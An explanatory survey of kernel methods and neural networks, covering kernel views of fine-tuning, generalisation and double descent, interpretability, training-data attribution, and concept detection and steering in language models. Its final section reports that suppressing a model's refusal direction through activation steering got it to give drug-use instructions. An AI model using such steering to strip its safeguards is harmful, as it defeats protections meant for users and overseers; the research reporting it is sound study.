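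### Does fine-tuning behave like kernel regression?

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset for a particular task. If the weights need to change only a little, fine-tuning may stay close to regression with the neural tangent kernel (NTK) computed at the pretrained weights. The features of this kernel come from pretraining, so it is very different from the NTK of a randomly initialized network.

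Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested this idea in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022). They used RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million weights, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They phrased each task as filling in a blank, for instance by adding "It was ..." to a film review and comparing the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". By their count, kernel regression performed about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. With 64 examples per class, it classified the sentiment of film reviews with 89.2% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for fine-tuning. When sorting questions by type, where the added text was only a colon, its accuracy was 77.8%, compared with 93.2% for fine-tuning.

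Malladi and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning follows the kernel's path, since similar accuracy does not prove that it does. On eight tasks, the linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning and the kernel stayed roughly fixed. These thresholds were generous, since a kernel counted as fixed if its entries changed by less than 200% on average. They also proved that very wide networks show kernel behaviour if pretraining has already nearly solved the task. This helps explain why the text added to each input matters. It turns the task into filling in a blank, which RoBERTa learned to do in pretraining, whereas a newly added output layer gives RoBERTa an unfamiliar task. Without the added text, the kernel fell up to 16 percentage points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap had been only three.

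Later results are mixed. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning, but its direction stays stable. If only the kernel's scale changes, the model follows the same path as it would with a fixed kernel, but at a different speed.

In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with LoRA, a common method that trains small additional matrices instead of all the weights, and added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. On film reviews, a strong penalty reduced the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation from 2.79 to 1.71, but lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 89.3%. Weak penalties increased the gap, to as much as 3.40, even though they kept the weights closer to their starting point.

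The type of training also matters. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and finds that reinforcement learning changes the model's features less. Measurements of the NTK in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with about three billion weights, also suggest that reinforcement learning is close to the kernel regime.

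Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, found that the weights of LLaMA-3-8B changed by less than 0.011 on average and took this as support for the kernel description. This is weak support because the model has eight billion weights, and billions of small changes can together alter the gradients that define the kernel. Kowsher and Chen treat the theory as a guide to design rather than an exact description. It predicts that the last tokens of a text carry the most useful training signal in models where each token can use only earlier ones. In nearly all of their tests on such models, backpropagating through only the last 100 to 500 tokens matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning.

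## Is generalisation better understood for kernels than for networks?

Researchers describe fine-tuning and wide networks in terms of kernels partly because kernel theory is reputed to be more complete. Domingos, for example, contrasts the well-developed mathematics of kernel machines with a poor understanding of deep learning. Much of this reputation concerns generalisation, meaning how well a model that fits its training examples predicts new ones, and theorists do understand this better for kernels. But the error bounds that made SVMs attractive in the 1990s are of little use for kernel methods that fit noisy data exactly. The more useful theory dates from about 2020 and predicts the average error instead of bounding the worst error.

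### What a norm bound promises

Take a kernel with k(x, x) ≤ 1, such as the Gaussian, and all the functions f in its RKHS whose norm is at most some number R chosen in advance. For two classes with labels y = ±1, a standard bound holds for all of these functions at once, with probability at least 95% over the choice of n training examples:

test error ≤ (share of training examples with yf(x) < 1) + 2R/√n + √(1.5/n)

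The middle term comes from how well the functions could fit random labels. If a coin toss gives each training example a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, the Rademacher complexity is the expected value of the largest average of σᵢf(xᵢ) that any of the functions achieves. It is close to 1 if the functions can fit almost any labels. For a kernel, it equals R/n times the expected length of Σᵢ σᵢΦ(xᵢ). The random signs make the terms largely cancel, so this length is at most about √n and the complexity is at most R/√n.

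With 60,000 examples, a function of norm 10 that satisfies yf(x) ≥ 1 on all of them has a test error of at most 8.7%. Like the SVM bound based on support vectors, this bound does not depend on the number of features. But at a norm of about 60, it reaches 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether a similar argument could work for deep networks. They gave the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images random labels and trained standard networks on them without changing any settings. The networks in the table used no weight decay, dropout or altered copies of the images.

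| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% |

Fitting random labels took only a few times as long as fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories, a network fitted random labels for 95% of the images.

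This rules out any explanation based only on how many functions a network can fit. After training on random CIFAR-10 labels, a network must have a test error of about 90%. A bound that depends only on the network's capacity has the same value for true labels, so it must also allow an error of about 90% for them, although the actual error was 14%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the reverse argument that if the networks could produce only simple functions, random labels should have caused a high training error.

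Explicit regularisation doesn't explain why networks generalise either. Turning off weight decay and random cropping lowered Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 89.1% to 85.8%. Accuracy fell further on ImageNet, from 77.8% to 59.8%, but that is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

The experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the function a model has learned. The kernel bound depends on that function's norm, which random labels increase. If k(x, x) = 1, the squared norm of a function that fits n random labels exactly is at least n on average, which makes the middle term at least 200%. True labels may need a much smaller norm, so the kernel bound can be lower for them than for random labels, but it works less well when only some of the labels are wrong.

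### Kernels that fit noisy labels

Two years later, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) showed in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* that kernel methods present the same puzzle. They trained Gaussian and Laplace kernels on six datasets until the predictions matched the training labels exactly, which is called interpolation. The table compares the resulting test errors with the lowest error they recorded at five checkpoints during gradual training, between one and 20 passes through the data.

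| Dataset | Gaussian, exact fit | Gaussian, best checkpoint | Laplace, exact fit | Laplace, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, in greyscale | 51.6% | 50.7% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 24.3% | 23.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| TIMIT (speech sounds) | 36.6% | 36.6% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| HINT-S (noisy speech) | 13.7% | 13.1% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
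| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 38.8% | 36.2% | 34.0% | 34.2% |

Choosing the checkpoint by its test error favours early stopping, yet stopping early rarely helped by as much as a percentage point.

Belkin and his co-authors then added noise to the labels. In one test, they used 15,000 MNIST digits and replaced 10% of the labels with random ones, in both the training and test data. One replacement in ten is correct by chance, so even a perfect classifier would have an error rate of 9%. From each method's error rate on clean data, we can calculate what its error rate on the noisy test data would be if the wrong training labels did no harm.

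| Method | Error, clean labels | Error, 10% random labels | Error if training noise did no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, exact fit | 2.1% | 12.2% | 10.9% |
| Laplace kernel, exact fit | 2.4% | 11.4% | 11.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 4.6% | 21.2% | 13.1% |

The wrong training labels reduced test accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point for the Laplace kernel, a little over one point for the Gaussian kernel, and eight points for the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the closest training example. All three fit the wrong labels perfectly, so the size of the drop depends on what a method predicts between the training examples.

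The norm bound can't explain the kernels' success. In a two-class problem where 10% of the labels are random, and so 5% are wrong, each label has a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If k(x, x) = 1, the squared norm of the interpolating function then averages at least 0.19n. The middle term of the bound is therefore typically at least 2√0.19, or 87%, however many examples there are, while the best possible error is 5%.

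Belkin and colleagues prove a stronger result for the Gaussian kernel. With noisy labels, the norm must eventually grow at least as fast as exp(B·n^(1/d)), where n is the number of examples, d is the number of input coordinates and B is a constant. This growth is nearly exponential, as they describe it, only when d is small. With 50 coordinates, going from a thousand examples to a million raises n^(1/50) only from 1.15 to 1.32. Their measurements are more convincing than the bound when there are many coordinates. On artificial data with 50 coordinates and two well-separated classes, making 1% of the labels random raised the norm more than tenfold, while the test error stayed at about 1%.

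How easily a method fits noise is also a poor guide to its accuracy. The Laplace kernel needed four passes through MNIST to fit the true labels and seven to fit random ones, much like the networks that Zhang's group tested. The Gaussian kernel needed 20 passes for the true labels and 873 for random ones, yet the two kernels had similar test errors when trained on the true labels.

These kernels have one layer and fixed features, so interpolating noisy data without much harm can't require depth or feature learning.

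### Double descent in linear regression

Linear regression can show why fitting noise is sometimes harmful and sometimes not. Suppose there are two features and two training examples, (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). Both labels should be 0, but the second is 0.1. The only weights that fit both labels are (0, 1). The small error produces a large weight because the fit divides it by the small difference between the examples in the second feature.

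If we add a third feature, equal to 0 in the first example and 1 in the second, infinitely many weight vectors fit the labels. The shortest is about (0, 0.01, 0.10), so the same error now produces weights only a tenth as large. Kernel regression without a penalty gives the shortest weight vector that fits, as does gradient descent on a linear model when the weights start at zero.

Adding features can therefore increase the test error until the model can just fit the training data, and reduce it after that. This pattern is called double descent, because the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again. A similar peak can appear as the number of examples grows. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derive a formula for it when N unrelated features have equal variance. If the target has variance 1, the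 label noise has variance σ² and α = n/N, the squared error relative to the noise-free target is

1 − α + σ²α/(1 − α) for α < 1, and σ²/(α − 1) for α > 1

The term 1 − α is the part of the target that n examples cannot determine, and the rest of the error comes from noise. The table gives the error for 100 features and σ² = 0.2. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

| Training examples | No penalty | Best ridge penalty |
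|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 90 | 1.90 | 0.40 |
| 110 | 2.00 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Without a penalty, going from 50 to 90 examples almost triples the error. A suitable ridge penalty removes this peak in the error. Canatar and his co-authors found the same kind of peak when they added label noise to MNIST and CIFAR-10 and fitted a Gaussian kernel. That peak came entirely from variance, meaning differences between predictors trained on different samples.

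### Benign overfitting

In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts almost as well as if it had ignored the noise. This happens when the features have very unequal variances. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 10 strong features of variance 1 that determine the answer, and 100,000 irrelevant weak features of variance 0.0001.

The weak features add 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10 to the inner product of an example with itself. For two different examples, the weak features' contributions mostly cancel, leaving about 0.03. The kernel matrix is therefore close to the matrix for the strong features alone, with 10 added to each diagonal entry, as a ridge penalty would. Fitting the labels perfectly with all the features thus gives nearly the same predictions as ridge regression on the 10 strong ones.

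The fitted function still contains the noise, but it stores each training example's error along that example's own pattern of weak features. A new input has a different pattern, so the stored errors hardly affect its prediction. In this case, they raise the test error by about 2% of the noise variance. With only 2,000 weak features of the same total variance, the patterns overlap much more, and the increase is about 100% of the noise variance. The Laplace kernel has many features with small eigenvalues, which probably helps explain why it lost so little accuracy on noisy digits.

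### Predicting the learning curve

These examples are special cases of a formula for the average test error of kernel ridge regression. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived it in two ways. One tracks how the error changes when the training set grows by one example, and the other uses the replica method from physics. The formula needs the kernel's eigenvalues λᵢ and the size vᵢ of the target's component along each eigenfunction. In the version that Karkada and colleagues use, we first find the number κ that satisfies

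Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ = n

where δ is the amount that the ridge penalty adds to the diagonal of the kernel matrix. The fraction Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) is the share of component i that the method learns on average. The expected squared error on noisy test labels is then approximately

(Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ²) × n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²)

Without a penalty, the shares Lᵢ add up to n, and the components with the largest eigenvalues get the largest shares. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, this reproduces the rule that a component of degree k takes about dᵏ examples to learn.

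The factor on the right measures the damage from overfitting. With 100 equal features and 90 examples, every share is 0.9 and the factor is 10, which produces the peak in the double-descent table. With 100,000 weak features, most of the shares are about 0.01, so the sum of their squares is small and the factor is 1.02.

The formula also explains why one task can be harder than another for the same kernel. Canatar's team used the NTK of a two-layer network to distinguish 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were almost the same for both pairs of digits. But for 0s and 1s, more of the target lay along the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues, and the error fell faster, as the formula predicted.

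The derivation is exact only in a limit of infinitely many examples, and it treats the eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian variables, which they aren't. Its predictions still match experiments closely, often with only a few examples. Norm bounds, by contrast, are rigorous but have to cover the worst case.

Using the formula normally requires computing a large kernel matrix to find its eigenvalues. Karkada's team instead estimates the eigenvalues from the covariance of the raw inputs, using the approximation that explained why cubic functions of a high-variance direction are easier to learn. They then write the target as a sum of polynomials along the main directions of the data. These two steps were enough to predict learning curves on images for several kernels, including on tasks with real labels, such as telling vehicles from animals.

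The method still needs many labels to measure the target's components. Estimating up to 30,000 components took about 80,000 examples, though the same estimates then work for different kernels. The approximation also fails if the kernel is too narrow or the data is too far from a Gaussian distribution. It is therefore less accurate on MNIST and on a table of mushroom characteristics than on more complex photographs.

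### Theories of networks that learn features

In a feature-learning network the kernel changes during training, so its initial eigenvalues no longer determine the error. Helias and colleagues compare this with engine design, where engineers can use thermodynamics to simulate an engine before they build it. No comparable theory predicts how well a network architecture will perform before an expensive training run.

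Exact predictions exist for networks on simplified problems. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) analyses nonlinear networks whose width is proportional to the number of inputs and which have about as many training examples as weights. The theory predicts the lowest test error that any method could achieve with a given amount of data. It also predicts when the hidden units start to match those of the target network, which happens first in the early layers.

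The theory assumes that the inputs are random Gaussian numbers and that the target is a network with random weights and the same architecture as the learner. It also doesn't describe training. In one experiment, the learner started close to the target so that the best achievable error could be measured. Ordinary training can get stuck at a worse solution, depending on the target.

Other theories apply to a wider range of networks but need information from training. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) follows the tangent kernel through a training run. It breaks down the test error by separating the directions in which training can change the outputs from those in which it can't. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives error guarantees for fully connected networks if a few large eigenvalues dominate their learned features. Checking that condition requires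 a trained network, whereas the eigenvalues of a fixed kernel can be computed before fitting.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic about a theory that predicts broad averages, as physics does for gases, without describing every weight. Some of these predictions are already useful. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls with more data and larger models, and developers use them to decide how to divide their computing resources. Theory also shows how to transfer settings such as the learning rate from a small network to a large one. But developers fit scaling laws to earlier training runs instead of deriving them from the data and the architecture. Simon and colleagues also list the neural feature ansatz as a regularity, though it has known counterexamples. They acknowledge that theory still plays little part in everyday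 deep learning.

Theorists can already solve kernel regression, but it is less clear how much the solution reveals about neural networks. In the feature-learning networks that Karkada's team trained, the time needed to learn a polynomial was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the polynomial's kernel eigenvalue. Belkin argued in 2018 that understanding deep learning required understanding kernels first. His survey *Fit without fear* (2021) is more cautious and leaves open whether kernels can fully explain generalisation in neural networks.

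## Are kernel methods easier to interpret than deep networks?

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton complains that researchers call linear models interpretable and deep networks opaque without saying what they mean. "Opaque" can mean that the training procedure is hard to analyse, that a particular prediction is hard to explain, or that the learned features are hard to read. Kernel methods have a clear advantage only in the first sense. Kernel theory can predict how quickly a model's average error will fall, for example, but this does not explain why a model rejected a particular loan application.

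Kernel ridge regression does have an advantage in interpretability. We can prove that its training will reach a unique solution, even on a dataset nobody has seen yet, a property Lipton calls algorithmic transparency. Ordinary deep networks have no such guarantee. Kernel methods that learn their features, such as recursive feature machines (RFMs), lose part of this advantage.

### Explaining one prediction

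An SVM scores a new input x by adding up one term for each support vector:

D(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢk(xᵢ, x) + b

The full explanation of why Cortes and Vapnik's digit-9 classifier labels an image a 9 is therefore a list of 2,765 numbers, each attached to a training image. The survey *Explainable AI* (2021) nevertheless lists the SVM as a transparent method, along with logistic regression, and requires that a person could work through a transparent model by hand.

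A person can sometimes interpret a model with a linear kernel. The sum over support vectors reduces to one weight per input, given by the vector w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, so the support vectors are no longer needed. If the inputs are quantities such as age and income, we can read off how much each one adds to the score. A model with a degree-2 polynomial kernel can also be reduced to a list of weights, but the list includes a weight for every product of two inputs. A model with a Gaussian kernel has no finite list of weights to read.

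We can still look at the training images that most affect a prediction. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, did this for a Gaussian SVM and a convolutional network trained to distinguish dogs from fish. In the SVM, an image's influence depended mostly on its pixel-by-pixel distance from the test image. That explanation is easy to state, but similar pixels are a poor reason to classify an image as a fish.

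Even linear models can be hard to interpret. Lipton points out that the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. A linear model with thousands of inputs may be harder to follow than a small neural network.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends models that are short enough to read in full. One of them uses three rules to predict whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors. Short models also leave less room for typing errors. If clerks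 mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

COMPAS is neither a kernel method nor a deep network, and Rudin considers it opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. The comparison is still relevant because Rudin reports that standard machine-learning methods also do about equally well on this problem. So for data with meaningful columns, someone who needs a readable model has better options than a Gaussian SVM. Nobody has a three-rule model for recognising objects in photographs, although Rudin argues that even image networks can be designed to be partly interpretable.

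### What an exact formula is good for

Kernel ridge regression has an explicit formula for its predictions, but this doesn't make it less of a black box than a deep network. A network's weights and activation functions also define a formula, and with the path kernel we can even rewrite a trained network as a sum over its training examples. A person can't read a formula with thousands of terms and find a reason for the prediction that they could repeat or dispute.

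A better defence of kernel methods is that their formula gives exact answers to questions about the data. Let G = (K + λI)⁻¹, where λ is the total amount added to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, and let k(x) list the kernel values between x and the training examples. Removing example i and fitting again lowers the prediction at x by exactly

aᵢ (k(x)ᵀG)ᵢ / Gᵢᵢ

Changing the label yᵢ by δ changes the prediction by δ(k(x)ᵀG)ᵢ. A bank could therefore work out, without retraining, whether correcting one wrong label in its training data would have changed an applicant's score, provided it kept the same kernel and penalty.

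The effect of removing an example can differ greatly from the example's term in the prediction, aᵢk(x, xᵢ). Suppose the training set contains the same example twice, with label 1, and λ = 0.01. If k(x, x) = 1, the prediction at that point is 0.995, and each copy contributes half of it. Removing one copy lowers the prediction only to 0.990, because the coefficient of the other copy nearly doubles. Removing both lowers it to zero. Someone who read the terms as causes would wrongly conclude that both copies were needed.

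The kernel formula also avoids one of Rudin's objections to explanations of black boxes, because it describes the model's own calculation exactly. Many such explanations come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and even a perfect imitation may rely on different inputs. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. COMPAS may instead depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Although the kernel formula avoids this problem, it doesn't identify which property of an input mattered.

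### Training examples as explanations for networks

Deep networks can also explain predictions by training examples. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, start from the fact that a network's output is linear in its last hidden layer, f(x) = w·h(x). Suppose that training penalises λ‖w‖² and has reached a point where the slope of the total loss with respect to w is zero. Then

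w = Σᵢ αᵢh(xᵢ), with αᵢ = −(1/2λn) ∂ℓᵢ/∂f(xᵢ)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. The prediction is therefore f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ h(xᵢ)·h(x), which has the same form as a kernel predictor. An example has a large term if the loss is still sensitive to its output and its features resemble those of the new input. For a network that somebody else has trained, Yeh and colleagues refit only the last layer to reproduce the original outputs. With a standard image network on CIFAR-10, this took less than a minute, and the correlation between the old and new outputs was almost 1.

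Negative terms can be the most informative. One network classified an antelope as a deer. The training images that counted most against "antelope" showed antelopes with other animals but were labelled as the other animal. The error came from the labelling, which a person could fix.

These explanations depend only on the representation in the final layer, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out. They show how that layer combines its features, but not how the training data shaped the features. Different methods can also disagree. *Model-Agnostic Explanations using Minimal Forcing Subsets* (2020) compares three methods on a classifier of dogs and fish. Some supporting images with the test image's label were the same across methods, but those with the other label tended to differ.

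An obvious test of these methods is to retrain without some of the data. Koh and Liang use the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate the effect of removing an example. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched the results of retraining. But the derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, and Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) found in *TRAK* that such estimates did poorly on deep networks.

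TRAK handles the problem by turning the network into a kernel method. It uses the neural tangent kernel at the end of training instead of the beginning, so each example's feature vector is a gradient with one entry for every weight. A network may have millions or billions of weights, so TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector φ, which approximately preserves the inner products. The score of training example i for a new input x is then

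φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(xᵢ) × (1 − pᵢ)

where the rows of Φ are the vectors of all the training examples and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of example i. Examples that the network already classifies with confidence therefore get low scores. Finally, TRAK averages over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data, and shrinks small scores to zero. Using random parts helps with duplicates, since one copy matters more when the other is missing.

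To test the scores, Park and colleagues drew 100 random halves of a training set and trained five networks on each. For each test example, they added up the scores of the training examples in each half and checked how well the totals ranked the networks' outputs. TRAK did about as well as the best earlier method, which can require retraining tens of thousands of networks, but TRAK used less than a hundredth of the computation on average. They tested it on image classifiers and on BERT, a language model. For a question about the musical genre of the band Lindisfarne, the most helpful training example was a question about the music at a nightclub. *CopyrightShield* (2024) later used the same kind of gradient kernel to trace the output of image generators back to their training images.

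Kernel theory can therefore provide useful explanations of a network's predictions in terms of its training examples, but these are estimates, while the same kind of explanation is exact for kernel ridge regression.

### Reading the features

A fixed kernel has no learned features to read, because everything specific to the task is in the coefficients. But an RFM learns a readable matrix M that reweights its inputs. On tabular data, Beaglehole and colleagues use the diagonal of the average gradient outer product (AGOP) in xRFM to show which columns matter for each group of examples.

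The AGOP also applies to networks. In UC San Diego's *How Do Neural Networks Learn?*, Daniel Beaglehole says that with this formula "one can simply interpret which features the network is using". For a network that detects glasses, the AGOP would emphasise the upper part of the face. This helps catch a network that relies on the background, but it only shows where the relevant information is. Rudin makes the same criticism of saliency maps, which highlight the important parts of an image. In one example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked nearly identical. Likewise, the equal weights in the AGOP for XOR don't show that the answer depends on the product of the coordinates.

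Researchers have read more specific concepts from the activations of language models, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few patterns at a time. Anthropic used one to find a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, and strengthening that pattern made Claude's answers focus on the bridge. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, and found that the differences on the first few tokens of random text were enough to identify the subject.

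Sparse autoencoders find patterns without a specified target, so isolating a particular concept, such as harmfulness, can be hard. In MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan compares using them this way to fishing for one species with a big net.

### Finding concepts with recursive feature machines

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use RFMs for a more targeted search. They start with prompts that people have labelled according to whether they contain a concept, sometimes as few as 64. The method then has three steps:

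1. At each layer of the language model, train an RFM to predict the label from the activations at the last token.
2. Take the directions with the most weight in each RFM's AGOP as that layer's concept vectors.
3. Measure the activations along these vectors at every layer, and train a final predictor on the combined measurements.

They tested this on two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, and on Gemma-2-9B. The table compares the best of four detectors that use an RFM with the best of four that use only linear or logistic regression. It also shows the results of asking the language model itself, or OpenAI's GPT-4o, to judge the text. The first three rows give accuracy with the smaller Llama model. The other rows give the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, with the larger Llama model.

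| Task | With an RFM | Linear or logistic only | Asking the model | Asking GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements (HaluEval) | 93.8% | 93.5% | 60.0% | 65.2% |
| False statements (FAVA) | 68.4% | 66.1% | 54.3% | 66.9% |
| Queries likely to cause errors (HaluEval-Wild) | 70.2% | 68.6% | 39.9% | 46.2% |
| Harmful content (AgentHarm) | 0.850 | 0.825 | 0.426 | 0.127 |
| Toxic content (ToxicChat) | 0.751 | 0.754 | 0.588 | 0.544 |
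| Untruthful answers (TruthGen) | 0.909 | 0.907 | 0.892 | 0.899 |

Reading the activations was often far more accurate than asking the model. Using a kernel method instead of a linear one to read them added much less. On FAVA and HaluEval-Wild, the kernel method's lead over linear methods was smaller than the reported margins of error, and on ToxicChat it did slightly worse than they did.

A successful detector shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but the language model may not use that information. Steering tests whether it does by adding a multiple of the concept vector to the activations at each layer while the model generates text. Beaglehole and colleagues asked models to restate a Python program while steering them towards JavaScript. On average, GPT-4o rated the results from RFM vectors highest, ahead of those from linear and logistic regression. Principal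 component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variation, produced no valid translations. The team ran 15 of the top-rated programs, and 14 worked. For translation between human languages, all the methods did about equally well.

These comparisons leave out simpler alternatives. *AxBench* (2025) argues that researchers should compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning, on long texts and a wide range of concepts. The natural baseline here would be prompting the model to write JavaScript. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) uses RFMs as one of five ways to extract a concept vector, and the other four are linear.

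Beaglehole's team published a larger study in Science in February 2026. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), it covered 512 concepts, including fears, moods and places, in openly available models such as Llama and DeepSeek. Finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one GPU. Newer and larger models were easier to steer. The method also worked as an attack: when the team weakened the concept of refusal, a model gave instructions for using cocaine. The team could not test closed models such as Claude, because steering requires access to a model's activations.

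Beaglehole and colleagues don't know why the same vector can both detect and steer a concept. English and Chinese are trivial to tell apart because they use different characters, but there is no obvious reason why the direction that separates them should also turn an English answer into a Chinese one. Beaglehole and colleagues also note that some concepts do not correspond to a single direction or a small set of directions.

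Steering does not always last, either. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards an irrelevant subject, body positions, while it answered a mathematics question. They found that the model could correct itself and return to the question. They identified some of the patterns involved but could not trace the whole mechanism because they had a sparse autoencoder for only one layer.
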